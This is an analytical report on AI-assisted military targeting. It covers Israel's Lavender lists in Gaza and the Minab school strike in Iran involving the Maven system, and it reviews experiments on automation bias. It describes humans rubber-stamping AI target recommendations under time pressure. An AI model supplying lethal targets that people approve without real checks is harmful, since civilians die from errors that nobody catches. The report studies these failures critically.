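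The officers also disagree with each other. One, E., said that mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. Another said that a few weeks into the war, when ground troops entered Gaza, the army extended its tracking to everyone Lavender had marked. If E. is right, the bombing of junior militants was ending at about the time the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists, and the lists may have led to far fewer strikes than the figure of 37,000 suggests.

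RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that nobody without access to the systems can fully check the reports.

### What a 10% error rate means

If 10% of the 37,000 people on the list were not militants, the list contained 3,700 mistakes. The number of wrongful deaths could differ from this figure, because the army did not bomb everyone on the list and a strike on a wrongly listed person could also kill their family.

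The sample was large enough to give a reasonable estimate for the names it covered. If it had 300 names, a list of 37,000 would probably contain about 2,400 to 5,000 mistakes.

The threshold could matter much more. B. said that officers lowered it on days when they ran out of targets, and that the list peaked at 37,000 people. Suppose 20,000 people score above a strict threshold and 10% of them are mistakes. Officers then lower the threshold and add 17,000 people with weaker evidence against them, of whom 30% are mistakes. The full list would contain 7,100 mistakes, or 19%. Abraham does not report which threshold the army tested.

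The list's size is another reason to doubt that 90% accuracy held for all of it. A list of 37,000 that is 90% correct contains 33,300 real militants. According to +972 Magazine, Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Islamic Jihad had members too, so 33,300 is possible, but Lavender would have had to find most of the militants in both groups. More likely, accuracy was lower when the list was at its peak, or the list used a broader definition of a militant. B. recalled times when a broader definition brought in police officers and civil defense workers.

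Even a fairly accurate system makes many mistakes if an army uses it often enough. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that analysts had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that AI could produce 100 in a day. If half of the analysts' targets had been wrong, they would have made 25 mistakes a year. At 100 targets a day, a 10% error rate would produce as many in two and a half days.

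### Twenty seconds and a man's voice

At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 names would take one person about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. B. handled dozens of targets a day, so these checks would have taken perhaps 20 minutes of each shift. Officers assessed the risk to civilians separately.

Spending half an hour on each name would take 18,500 hours. The army's target center had hundreds of staff, and 200 people could do that work in about 12 eight-hour days. The staff had other duties, and investigating a suspect properly may take much longer than half an hour. Still, the army could probably have checked much more than it did if it had accepted a slower pace of strikes.

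One officer defended the shortcut by saying that in war there is no time to investigate every target. B. instead attributed the hurry to superiors shouting at the officers to bring them more targets.

Checking the suspect's sex can catch a mistake only if the person wrongly listed is a woman. The army reasoned that the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably there by mistake. But most of the wrongly listed people were probably men. According to B., the most common mistake came when a militant gave his phone to his son, older brother or another man. Lavender also flagged police officers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name and nickname.

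The table shows how many of the 3,700 mistakes the check would catch, depending on how many of them are women:

| Share of mistakes who are women | Mistakes caught | Mistakes left | Error rate after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 370 | 3,330 | 9.1% |
| 25% | 925 | 2,775 | 7.7% |
| 50% | 1,850 | 1,850 | 5.3% |

The check leaves half of the mistakes in place even in the last row, where the software is equally likely to list a man or a woman by mistake. The first row is probably closest to what B. described, and in that row the check hardly changes the error rate.

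A longer check would help only if the reviewer consulted different evidence. An officer who spends 20 minutes rereading the phone records that produced the score may reach the same wrong answer. The old rule of two independent sources was meant to prevent this. But former senior officials told the Post that intelligence reports often did not state whether information came from a person or from AI. An officer could therefore count one phone as two sources. Laboratory experiments test a related weakness called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

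### Why the army learned little from wrong strikes

A wrong strike rarely produces clear evidence of the mistake. Israeli intelligence knew little about junior militants before the war, and many bodies remained under rubble. If a man's phone stops transmitting after a strike on his house, the software cannot determine whether he was a fighter. The officer who approved the strike has usually moved on, and one of Abraham's sources recalled that "you immediately move on to the next target."

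The Times found that the military often failed to review civilian harm after strikes, according to The Jerusalem Post. The IDF says it examines exceptional incidents. But with a known error rate of 10%, a mistaken strike on one family would not have been exceptional, and an inquiry limited to unusual cases would miss most such strikes. This corresponds to the case in the earlier model of the update cycle where people notice almost no failures and fixing faults faster does not help.

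The estimates of civilian deaths had the same problem. The Times called the method a crude statistical model that relied mainly on mobile phone use in an area. If it underestimated the number of people in a house, officers could unknowingly approve a strike that exceeded their limit. They would have needed a count of the dead to correct the model.

The military found some faults in its software. Hamas members used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and an internal audit found that a program could not distinguish the code from talk about fruit. Unit 8200 later increased its recruitment of Arabic speakers, including some to evaluate its AI systems. This kind of mistake is relatively easy to discover because an Arabic speaker can read the conversation and see the error.

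The Lieber Institute, a center for the law of war at the US military academy at West Point, cites reports that facial recognition at checkpoints in Gaza flagged civilians as wanted militants, and that soldiers arrested and interrogated them. A wrongful arrest does serious harm, but the interrogator can discover the mistake and release the person.

### Whether the software or the orders mattered more

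Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch told +972 Magazine that the technology was a problem but that its use depended on human decisions. Commanders decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target at home, to accept more civilian deaths and to lower Lavender's threshold.

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, gives the software a larger role. According to an account in the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, the head of the military told the cabinet two days into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. When he was told that the army did not have that many approved targets, he said he did not care about targets and demanded that it bring down buildings. Ben Daniel argues that the intent came first and that AI provided the means by producing thousands of targets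 that officers could approve one at a time.

This exchange does not entirely support Ben Daniel's argument. A leader who does not care about targets might have ordered heavy bombing even without software to supply them. Half of the 2,687 targets that Israel struck in the first five days were "power targets", mostly high-rises and public buildings. An army can find high-rises without scoring 2.3 million people. The approval to adopt Lavender's lists automatically came about a week after those strikes.

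Figures collected by +972 Magazine allow a rough comparison with earlier wars in Gaza. The daily rates are simple averages.

| Operation | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to November 10 | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

In 2021 the army already had software that produced 100 new targets a day, yet it struck fewer targets per day than in 2008 or 2012. After ten days, the air force had no targets of military value left. The pace of strikes tripled in 2023, when commanders widened the definition of a target and accepted more civilian deaths. This suggests the software alone did not cause the increase. The comparison is limited because the 2021 operation was short, had narrower aims and used early versions of the tools.

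But officers could not have found tens of thousands of junior militants by hand while keeping up that pace. Software may also have made approval easier for the people involved. B. said of the killing, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." Like many colleagues, B. had lost people on October 7, and trusted a statistical system more than a grieving soldier.

Responsibility probably cannot be divided into shares between the software and the new orders, because their effects multiply. If software tripled the number of strikes and new orders allowed four times as many civilian deaths in each, the permitted deaths would rise twelvefold. Keeping the old limits on civilian deaths would have prevented much of the harm even with Lavender in use.

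### The legal duty to verify

Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. Israel has not joined the protocol, but states widely accept this duty as customary law that binds everyone. In its reply, the IDF also said that analysts must verify targets, so the legal dispute is mostly about what was feasible.

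The IDF told the Times that the conditions of this war affected its ability to take feasible precautions. That argument is strong when a rocket crew is about to fire, because people may die if a strike is delayed by ten minutes. It is much weaker for a low-ranking militant at home with his family. One intelligence officer nicknamed such militants "garbage targets" because they mattered so little. The army chose when to attack them, and a second check is usually feasible when a strike can wait a day.

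The IDF is right that commanders are legally judged by what they knew before a strike. But according to Abraham's sources, the army knew that about one name in ten was wrong and that officers could not tell which. A commander in that position knows only that a particular man is probably a militant. The law sets no minimum probability for a strike, but it does require feasible steps to reduce the doubt.

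Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and warned that they could lead to violations of the laws of war. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that went further and found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. If the officers' accounts are accurate, that conclusion is well founded for the way the army used Lavender in late 2023. It would not follow if an analyst used the same scores only to decide whom to investigate.

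### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had reached nearly 200 times its prewar level in March 2024. The story, which Fortune (2025) carried, drew on internal company information and is strong evidence that the military came to rely much more on commercial AI. But the peak came months after the period Abraham's sources described, and the amount of use does not show how carefully officers checked the results.

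In August 2025, Abraham and The Guardian's Emma Graham-Harrison reported on a classified Israeli database of dead militants. It contained 8,900 names as of May 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Classified IDF Intel Reveals 83% of Palestinians Killed in Gaza Are Civilians* (2025). Roughly 53,000 Palestinians had been killed by then, so the count implies that some 83% of the dead were civilians. AURDIP's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that the army confirmed the database exists.

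The true share of civilians could be lower, because the army may have killed fighters whom it could not name. But Israeli officials' public claims of one or two civilian deaths per militant would require a great many such fighters. Even at two to one, about 17,700 of the dead would have been militants, twice the number listed in the database. The civilian share covers deaths of every kind, including those in ground fighting, so it does not give Lavender's error rate.

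The largest new body of testimony comes from *NAZA*, a documentary produced by The Guardian that premiered in Venice in September 2026. It is named after the Israeli army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The film presents accounts from 24 anonymous members of Israeli military and intelligence organizations, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). Its directors, Abraham and Szor, argue in *‘NAZA’* (2026) that these accounts show the killing of civilians was calculated and intentional.

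Twenty-four witnesses are many more than six, but some may be the same people, and Abraham also wrote the 2024 report. O'Donoghue (2026), in *The Real “NAZA”*, published by the pro-Israel media monitor HonestReporting, accuses the film of misleading editing and unsupported allegations. Two of the main examples, a cut in remarks by Israel's president and a claim about cases at the International Criminal Court, do not concern how officers checked targets, though careless editing elsewhere in the film would be a reason for caution. According to Jutarnji list's *Procurila šokantna svjedočanstva izraelskih obavještajaca o tajnim sustavima za likvidacije* (2026), Israel still officially maintains that it made great efforts to avoid civilian casualties.

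The military could settle much of the dispute over review by letting independent investigators examine a random sample of strikes from October and November 2023. For each one, they would need to know when an officer opened the file, what evidence the officer looked at and when the officer approved the strike.

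## Inquiries into the Minab school strike of February 2026

Journalists, lawyers and a UN fact-finding mission have traced the wrong target in the American strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, back more than ten years. The testimony from Gaza describes how officers reviewed targets in general, but it rarely follows one target from its first record to the bombing. The Pentagon has not published its own inquiry into the Minab strike, so most details about decisions inside the military come from unnamed officials.

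### The strike and the death toll

Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school on the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, reports that 170 to 264 pupils were there and that three missiles struck the compound. The UN mission counted two. After the first impact, the principal moved children into a prayer room and called parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room. It is not publicly known whether anyone in the US military checked the result of the first impact before the next missile arrived.

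Fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States is known to operate in this war. Within two weeks, a preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault, according to an official cited by Michigan Public (2026). President Trump at first blamed Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, but by late September the military had not officially acknowledged responsibility.

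Counts of the dead range from 156 to nearly 200. The lowest is in O'Connor's Newsweek analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), and the highest is in a July CNN report, whose opening Libnanews (2026) carried. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives the UN mission's figures. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a second CNN report, gives Iranian state media's figures. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and a speech published by OHCHR, *UN High Commisisoner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026), each give an early count.

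| Who gives the figure | When (2026) | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan Public | March | At least 165 | "Many" |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | March | At least 175 | "Scores" |
| Volker Türk, UN | March | 168 reported | Not given |
| Iranian state media | By July | 182 | 168 |
| CNN | July | Nearly 200 | Not given |
| UN fact-finding mission | By October | 157 | 123 |
| Newsweek | November | 156 | 120 |

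The number 168 appears once as the total death toll and once as the number of children killed, so someone may have confused the two. The two latest counts nearly agree and are the lowest, possibly because early lists included duplicates or missing people. Even by those counts, the strike was among the deadliest American attacks on civilians since 1988, when the warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard.

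### How a school stayed on the target list

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building in the same compound as a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2016 a fence separated the two. The building had lost its watchtowers and gained three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The school also had an online presence for years. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to Central Command, still classified the building as part of the base.

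One analyst noticed changes at the building and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times report. The tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

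The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the system in 2020. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of Project Maven, says targeting withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. In 2017 Shanahan could hardly find people to fill the jobs. These failures all predate the war with Iran, so urgency did not create the error.

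The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, three years after the fence appeared, and probably showed a separate school. CNN's sources describe some of the target information as a decade old. Both accounts could be right if planners had newer pictures but an older classification of the target.

Urgency mattered more in the last weeks before the war. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that hundreds of new locations were added to lists of potential targets, which greatly increased the material to review. Pentagon leaders kept pressing junior officers for targets, according to 袁 (2026), *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's summary of CNN's first report. Analysts had too little time to update everything, so they began with the targets that most directly threatened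 American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft.

That order was sensible, because a launcher can move and kill people the same day. The danger came from also striking the unchecked sites. Both databases indicated that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026) says that these alerts were part of the platform officers used to develop targets. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Common Dreams reports that two of the three attributed this to "expediency", because commanders did not want to delay the target lists at the start of the war.

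The warnings, as CNN's sources describe them, were about old intelligence rather than a school. They were attached to a large share of the list, so commanders could not use them to identify which entries were wrong. Commanders could have used the analyst's 2019 note for that, but it was in the other tool. Those who bypassed the warnings therefore accepted an unknown number of mistakes in unknown places, much as Israeli officers accepted mistakes when they adopted Lavender's lists with a known error rate.

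### The checks that remained

Other checks might have caught the mistake. Reviewers normally look over planned targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. An optional procedure called target vetting tests whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. One former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign, but it is also unclear whether Central Command used it.

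Military lawyers also review target lists, but Just Security points out that a lawyer who relied on the DIA's classification would have seen a naval base and had no reason to object. Reviewers who all use the same record can all miss the same error. Suppose each of three reviewers catches 80% of wrong targets. Fewer than one wrong target in 100 gets past all three if they use different evidence, but as many as one in five may do so if they all read the same database entry.

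Specialists in civilian harm could have provided other evidence, but Bloomberg reported in September that they did not assess the site. It linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon had dissolved its civilian protection mission as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "lethality" a priority. The military also keeps lists of protected places such as schools and hospitals. In March, the Associated Press reported that a Pentagon office had been discussing how to update outdated lists, and *Clarification* (Madhani, Frankel and colleagues, 2026) specified that these were the no-strike lists.

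At half an hour per site, a basic check of 1,000 fixed sites would have taken 50 analysts one ten-hour day. A recent image would probably have been enough for Minab, since pictures from December 2025 showed people playing in the schoolyard. Even a list of Iranian businesses included the school. The United States and Israel also chose the day the war began. Like strikes on junior militants in Gaza, a strike on a minor fixed building could usually wait, though a commander might answer that surprise was valuable and analysts were scarce.

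Just Security finds it difficult to reconcile such old data with the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, because the site was fixed and its conversion was visible in unclassified images. It doubts that the strike was a war crime, which would generally require intent, and considers dereliction of duty under US military law a more realistic charge. The UN mission, however, found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of attacking a civilian object.

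Just Security assumed in its argument about commanders that nobody had specifically warned them about the building. The warnings CNN's sources described were probably too general to contradict that assumption, but they would strengthen a case that commanders were derelict, because they suggest that commanders knew a required step was missing.

### What the Maven Smart System did

Palantir's Maven Smart System is a much broader tool than the image-recognition models that American forces first used in 2017. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and proposes routes and munitions. By clicking and dragging, officers can plan a strike in minutes, work that once took hours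 or days.

Accounts differ on the role of Anthropic's Claude, the language model inside Maven. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, Semafor, March 2026) says that Claude scans and summarizes documents for Maven, which can itself suggest and rank targets. The Decoder reports that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither says that Claude picked the school.

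O'Connor reports that the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in the first month. The first month's average was about 430 a day, almost exactly Israel's average in the first five weeks in Gaza. Planners had compiled much of the target list over years, so officers had more than 86 seconds to examine each target. But a list of that many targets is hard to recheck in the last two days before a war.

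In July, Cooper told the White House and the Pentagon that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, according to sources cited by Axios. If most of the targets had been used up within five months, commanders could probably have left an unverified building until the second week. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

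### Whether AI was to blame

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blamed human analysts for missing changes in satellite images and public information about the school. They said the base was a deliberate target, meaning one selected in advance, while AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti thought AI would probably have avoided the mistake, since an internet search could have turned up the school. But someone would have had to use AI for that purpose, and his claim is weak evidence about the software that officers did use.

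Six months later, Bloomberg reported accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary, they said that military records still labeled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven included it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) lists compressed timelines among the other failures the officials named.

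Both reports trace the error to people and old data, but they differ on whether Maven had a part in choosing a fixed, long-known site. Bloomberg's sources probably knew more, because they had taken part in the review and spoke after reviewers had collected interviews. But without seeing the review, outsiders cannot tell how reviewers established that staff trusted Maven too much, or whether those staff handled this target.

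In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. He is very likely right, and Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. Pentagon officials also stress that Maven does not independently select targets and that commanders decide. These points do not address the charge of overreliance, which, as in Gaza, is about what the human looked at before deciding.

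Without Maven, the wrong entry would still have been in the database, and armies have made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. But with slower planning, Central Command might have struck only a few hundred targets on the first day, starting with the most dangerous, and might not have reached a minor building in Minab before somebody checked it. Maven's speed could therefore have contributed to the deaths, even if its recommendation only repeated what was in the database.

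Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies current military tasks can speed up such errors. Just Security suggests that an outdated classification may also look more reliable once it comes out of an analytical system. The system's recommendation may not show that the record behind it is ten years old.

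### What one strike can and cannot show

An incident inquiry starts from the harm and works backward. At Minab, it can show that linking two databases, making an update after any of the reviews, obtaining a recent photograph or heeding the warnings would probably have saved the school. A US official told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved multiple layers. Each failure was necessary for this strike, so no single one can be named as the cause.

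The inquiry cannot show which failure matters most across the other targets, because it does not cover strikes in which the same failure did no harm or a check caught the mistake in time. Overreliance on Maven may have been widespread but usually harmless because most records were correct, or few officers may have relied on it too much, with Minab one of the few cases in which that mattered.

One case is not enough to estimate an error rate. If the school was the only wrong target among 13,000, the rate was below one in 10,000. But this mistake became widely known because it killed more than 100 children. If 2% of the target entries were out of date, 260 strikes would have hit the wrong kind of place, and many of those places might have been empty sheds or abandoned barracks that nobody investigated. The true rate could also be very low, and Minab a very unlucky exception.

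The published accuracy figures for Maven do not settle this. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, and under 30% in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures measure how well software recognizes objects in images, but at Minab the military already had the building in its records and had recorded its use incorrectly.

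The Pentagon could estimate the share of bad records, without knowing whom any strike killed, by checking 300 randomly chosen sites from the first day's list against satellite images taken just before the war. By the zero-failure rule, finding no errors would support a claim that fewer than 1% of the records were wrong, while six errors would suggest a rate of about 2%. To learn whether Maven raised the error rate, the Pentagon would also have to compare sites that the software recommended with similar ones that officers chose without it.

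### The damage assessment that nobody ordered

After a strike, the US military normally assesses the damage in three stages. The first two establish basic facts, including whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to determine what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. For Minab, the first two stages were complete within a week. Cohen's sources said that the third stage almost always follows a noteworthy strike immediately, but nobody had ordered it by early July.

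A US official explained this differently to Cohen, saying that the first review had shown the need for a thorough investigation by someone outside Central Command and the agencies involved, and that this investigation was meant to replace the third stage. This argument is reasonable, since the DIA had supplied the wrong classification and would have been reviewing its own work. But one of the sources said the investigation and the third stage could have gone ahead at the same time, with the DIA's analysis serving as evidence for the investigators.

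The same source suspected a political motive. In 2025 a third-stage assessment by the DIA had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear program. The assessment infuriated the White House, and the agency's director later lost the job. This makes the suspicion plausible, but it comes from one unnamed person.

The formal investigation has also produced nothing public. Two of the dates below come from Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) and Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026), and the rest come from the CNN, EconoTimes and Newsweek reports.

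| Date in 2026 | State of the inquiry |
|---|---|
| March | The Pentagon opens a formal investigation |
| April | The investigating general submits a first report to Central Command |
| May 19 | Cooper says the investigation is "coming to an end" |
| July 13 | Lawmakers demand the findings |
| October 13 | Representative Jason Crow asks for a release date by October 26 |
| October 15 | Bloomberg reports a plan to delay publication until after the midterm elections |
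| November 26 | The findings are still unpublished, three weeks after the elections |

The official told Cohen that Central Command held on to the April report because it needed to examine the failures further. In July, Trump doubted that a conclusive report was possible.

The military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck, an official told the Associated Press (2026), and one of CNN's sources said that officials knew within days how the mistake had happened. Recognizing a wrong strike and finding its cause are usually the slowest steps in the update cycle described earlier. But according to Cohen's sources, Central Command then restricted what investigators had learned in interviews to a handful of officers, while other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran. If the sources are right, the military itself withheld information that those commanders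 needed, whereas the Patriot's correction was late because of transport.

### New checks in Maven

Central Command eventually changed its procedures. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report from September, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven software. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more public information to the process and requires stronger reviews of planned targets before anyone authorizes a strike.

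These changes address the right weakness, because they give reviewers evidence from outside the old database. If Maven had compared the Minab entry with public maps or recent images in February, it might well have flagged the school. The Yeshiva World does not say when the changes were made. If most of them came after March, American forces had already struck 13,000 targets under the old procedures.

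Maven still cannot correct the official database. If an officer spots a wrong entry, the error remains until someone fixes it at the source, and it could reach another target list. The military has not published any test of how many civilian sites the new version catches or how many false alarms it raises.

False alarms could be a serious problem when time is short. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are really civilian. If Maven flags 90% of the civilian targets and 10% of the others, officers will receive 116 flags, only 18 of them correct. A team with a day to spare could examine every flag, but a commander under pressure to deliver a target list might bypass them, as commanders reportedly did with the warnings in February, unless the rules require someone to clear each flag before the strike.

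## Experiments on people checking AI recommendations

Some staff reportedly trusted Maven too much, a tendency called automation bias. Experimenters can measure this bias because they know which recommendations are wrong and can count how often people accept them.

### Advice from a random robot

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. The participant said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Participants did not know that the robot disagreed at random in half of the rounds.

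When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% online. They changed their decisions about the missile about as often. Accuracy fell from 72% for first answers to 54% after a disagreement in the laboratory, and from 65% to 41% online.

Uncertainty probably explains these results. Participants had only a brief memory of a symbol and nothing to check it against, and those who gave in had been less confident from the start than those who did not. Haste does not explain the results, because participants could take as long as they liked to answer. The online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Deferring made sense given that belief, but the belief was false, and nobody told them during the task which answers were right.

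There was no human adviser for comparison, so some participants might have deferred to any second opinion. Holbrook and colleagues also stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures.

### Experience with AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, and participants read that this adviser had been extensively tested and trained or was still being tested.

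Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people with a little background know enough to trust AI but too little to recognize its limits. The 16% estimate is uncertain because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's knowledge questions about AI correctly.

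People switched most often when the adviser was a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was still being tested, they switched more often for the AI than for the human analyst.

Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because half of the advice was correct. Participants had got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so most had little reason to stick to their own judgment.

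### Cadets and soldiers

Newer experiments with military participants found less deference. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to verify the answer.

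When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and the civilians 18%. Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when they read that the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when they read that it was not, while the civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases.

Kahn and colleagues cautiously suggest that military education explains the difference. The cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77% during practice compared with 52% for the civilians. The statistical comparison adjusts for practice scores and AI background. However, because the civilians took part in 2022, it cannot separate the effect of West Point from that of three years of change in public experience with AI.

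The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make excessive distrust, or algorithm aversion, far more common than excessive trust. That figure looks unreliable because the "rejections" seem to include many rounds in which the cadet was right and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change. The percentage is a share of 516 cadet trials, which is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, but advice that is right or wrong at random should contradict a participant in only about half of those rounds.

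The largest military study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a close replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians were at risk. More detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

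This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically trust a machine more than a colleague, but weaker evidence that they catch the machine's mistakes. If reviewers approved 80% of the wrong targets proposed by colleagues and 70% of those proposed by software, they would show algorithm aversion and still let most of the software's errors through. Shereshevsky also describes the work as a single study with clear limitations.

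For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed 54 officer cadets in Australia video clips of a person approaching a soldier. The cadets had to shoot if the person produced a weapon and hold fire if the object was a camera or phone. Some clips carried labels like those from image-recognition software, either correct or wrong, and others had none. The labels had no significant effect. The researchers suspected that the clips were too clear, so they blurred them for another 27 cadets. Correct decisions fell from 78% to 69%, but the labels still had no significant effect. With so few cadets, the blurred round could easily have missed an effect of ten percentage points.

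The cadets in both countries could see the aircraft or weapon themselves, whereas Holbrook's participants had to rely on memory. That difference may matter as much as military training. An officer in Gaza who listened only for a man's voice was in much the same position as Holbrook's participants.

### When time is short

Participants switched about three percentage points more often in Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, but those rounds had both shorter time limits and more heavily hidden aircraft, so the increase cannot be attributed to time alone. Most experiments that vary time separately come from medicine and security screening.

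Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task with AI advice two weeks later. Half the images in each session had a time limit. The AI improved accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases wrong advice replaced an estimate that had been correct. The time limit made these reversals more serious, because hurried experts moved further toward the wrong figure, but it did not make them more frequent. Experienced experts relied on the AI less.

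Some of that 7% may not be due to the AI, since an expert who judges the same image twice, two weeks apart, will not always give the same answer. A group that worked without the AI both times would have shown how often this happens.

Time pressure also worsens people's own judgment. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy fell from 90.4% under low time pressure to 83.7% under high pressure, mostly because screeners missed more of the objects they were looking for. Software meant to help made accuracy slightly worse. In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, 60 people compared pairs of faces without AI. With limits of four or two seconds, they became more inclined to answer that both pictures showed the same person. A similar bias among people checking a suspect's identity would lead them to confirm more wrong matches.

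The time a person needs to check a recommendation depends on the task. Earlier studies cited in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people usually need five or six seconds to compare two faces. Accuracy was about 60% when the faces appeared for 0.2 seconds and close to 90% at two seconds. Twenty seconds, the review time one Israeli officer reported, would be plenty for comparing photographs but far too little for reading a suspect's phone records.

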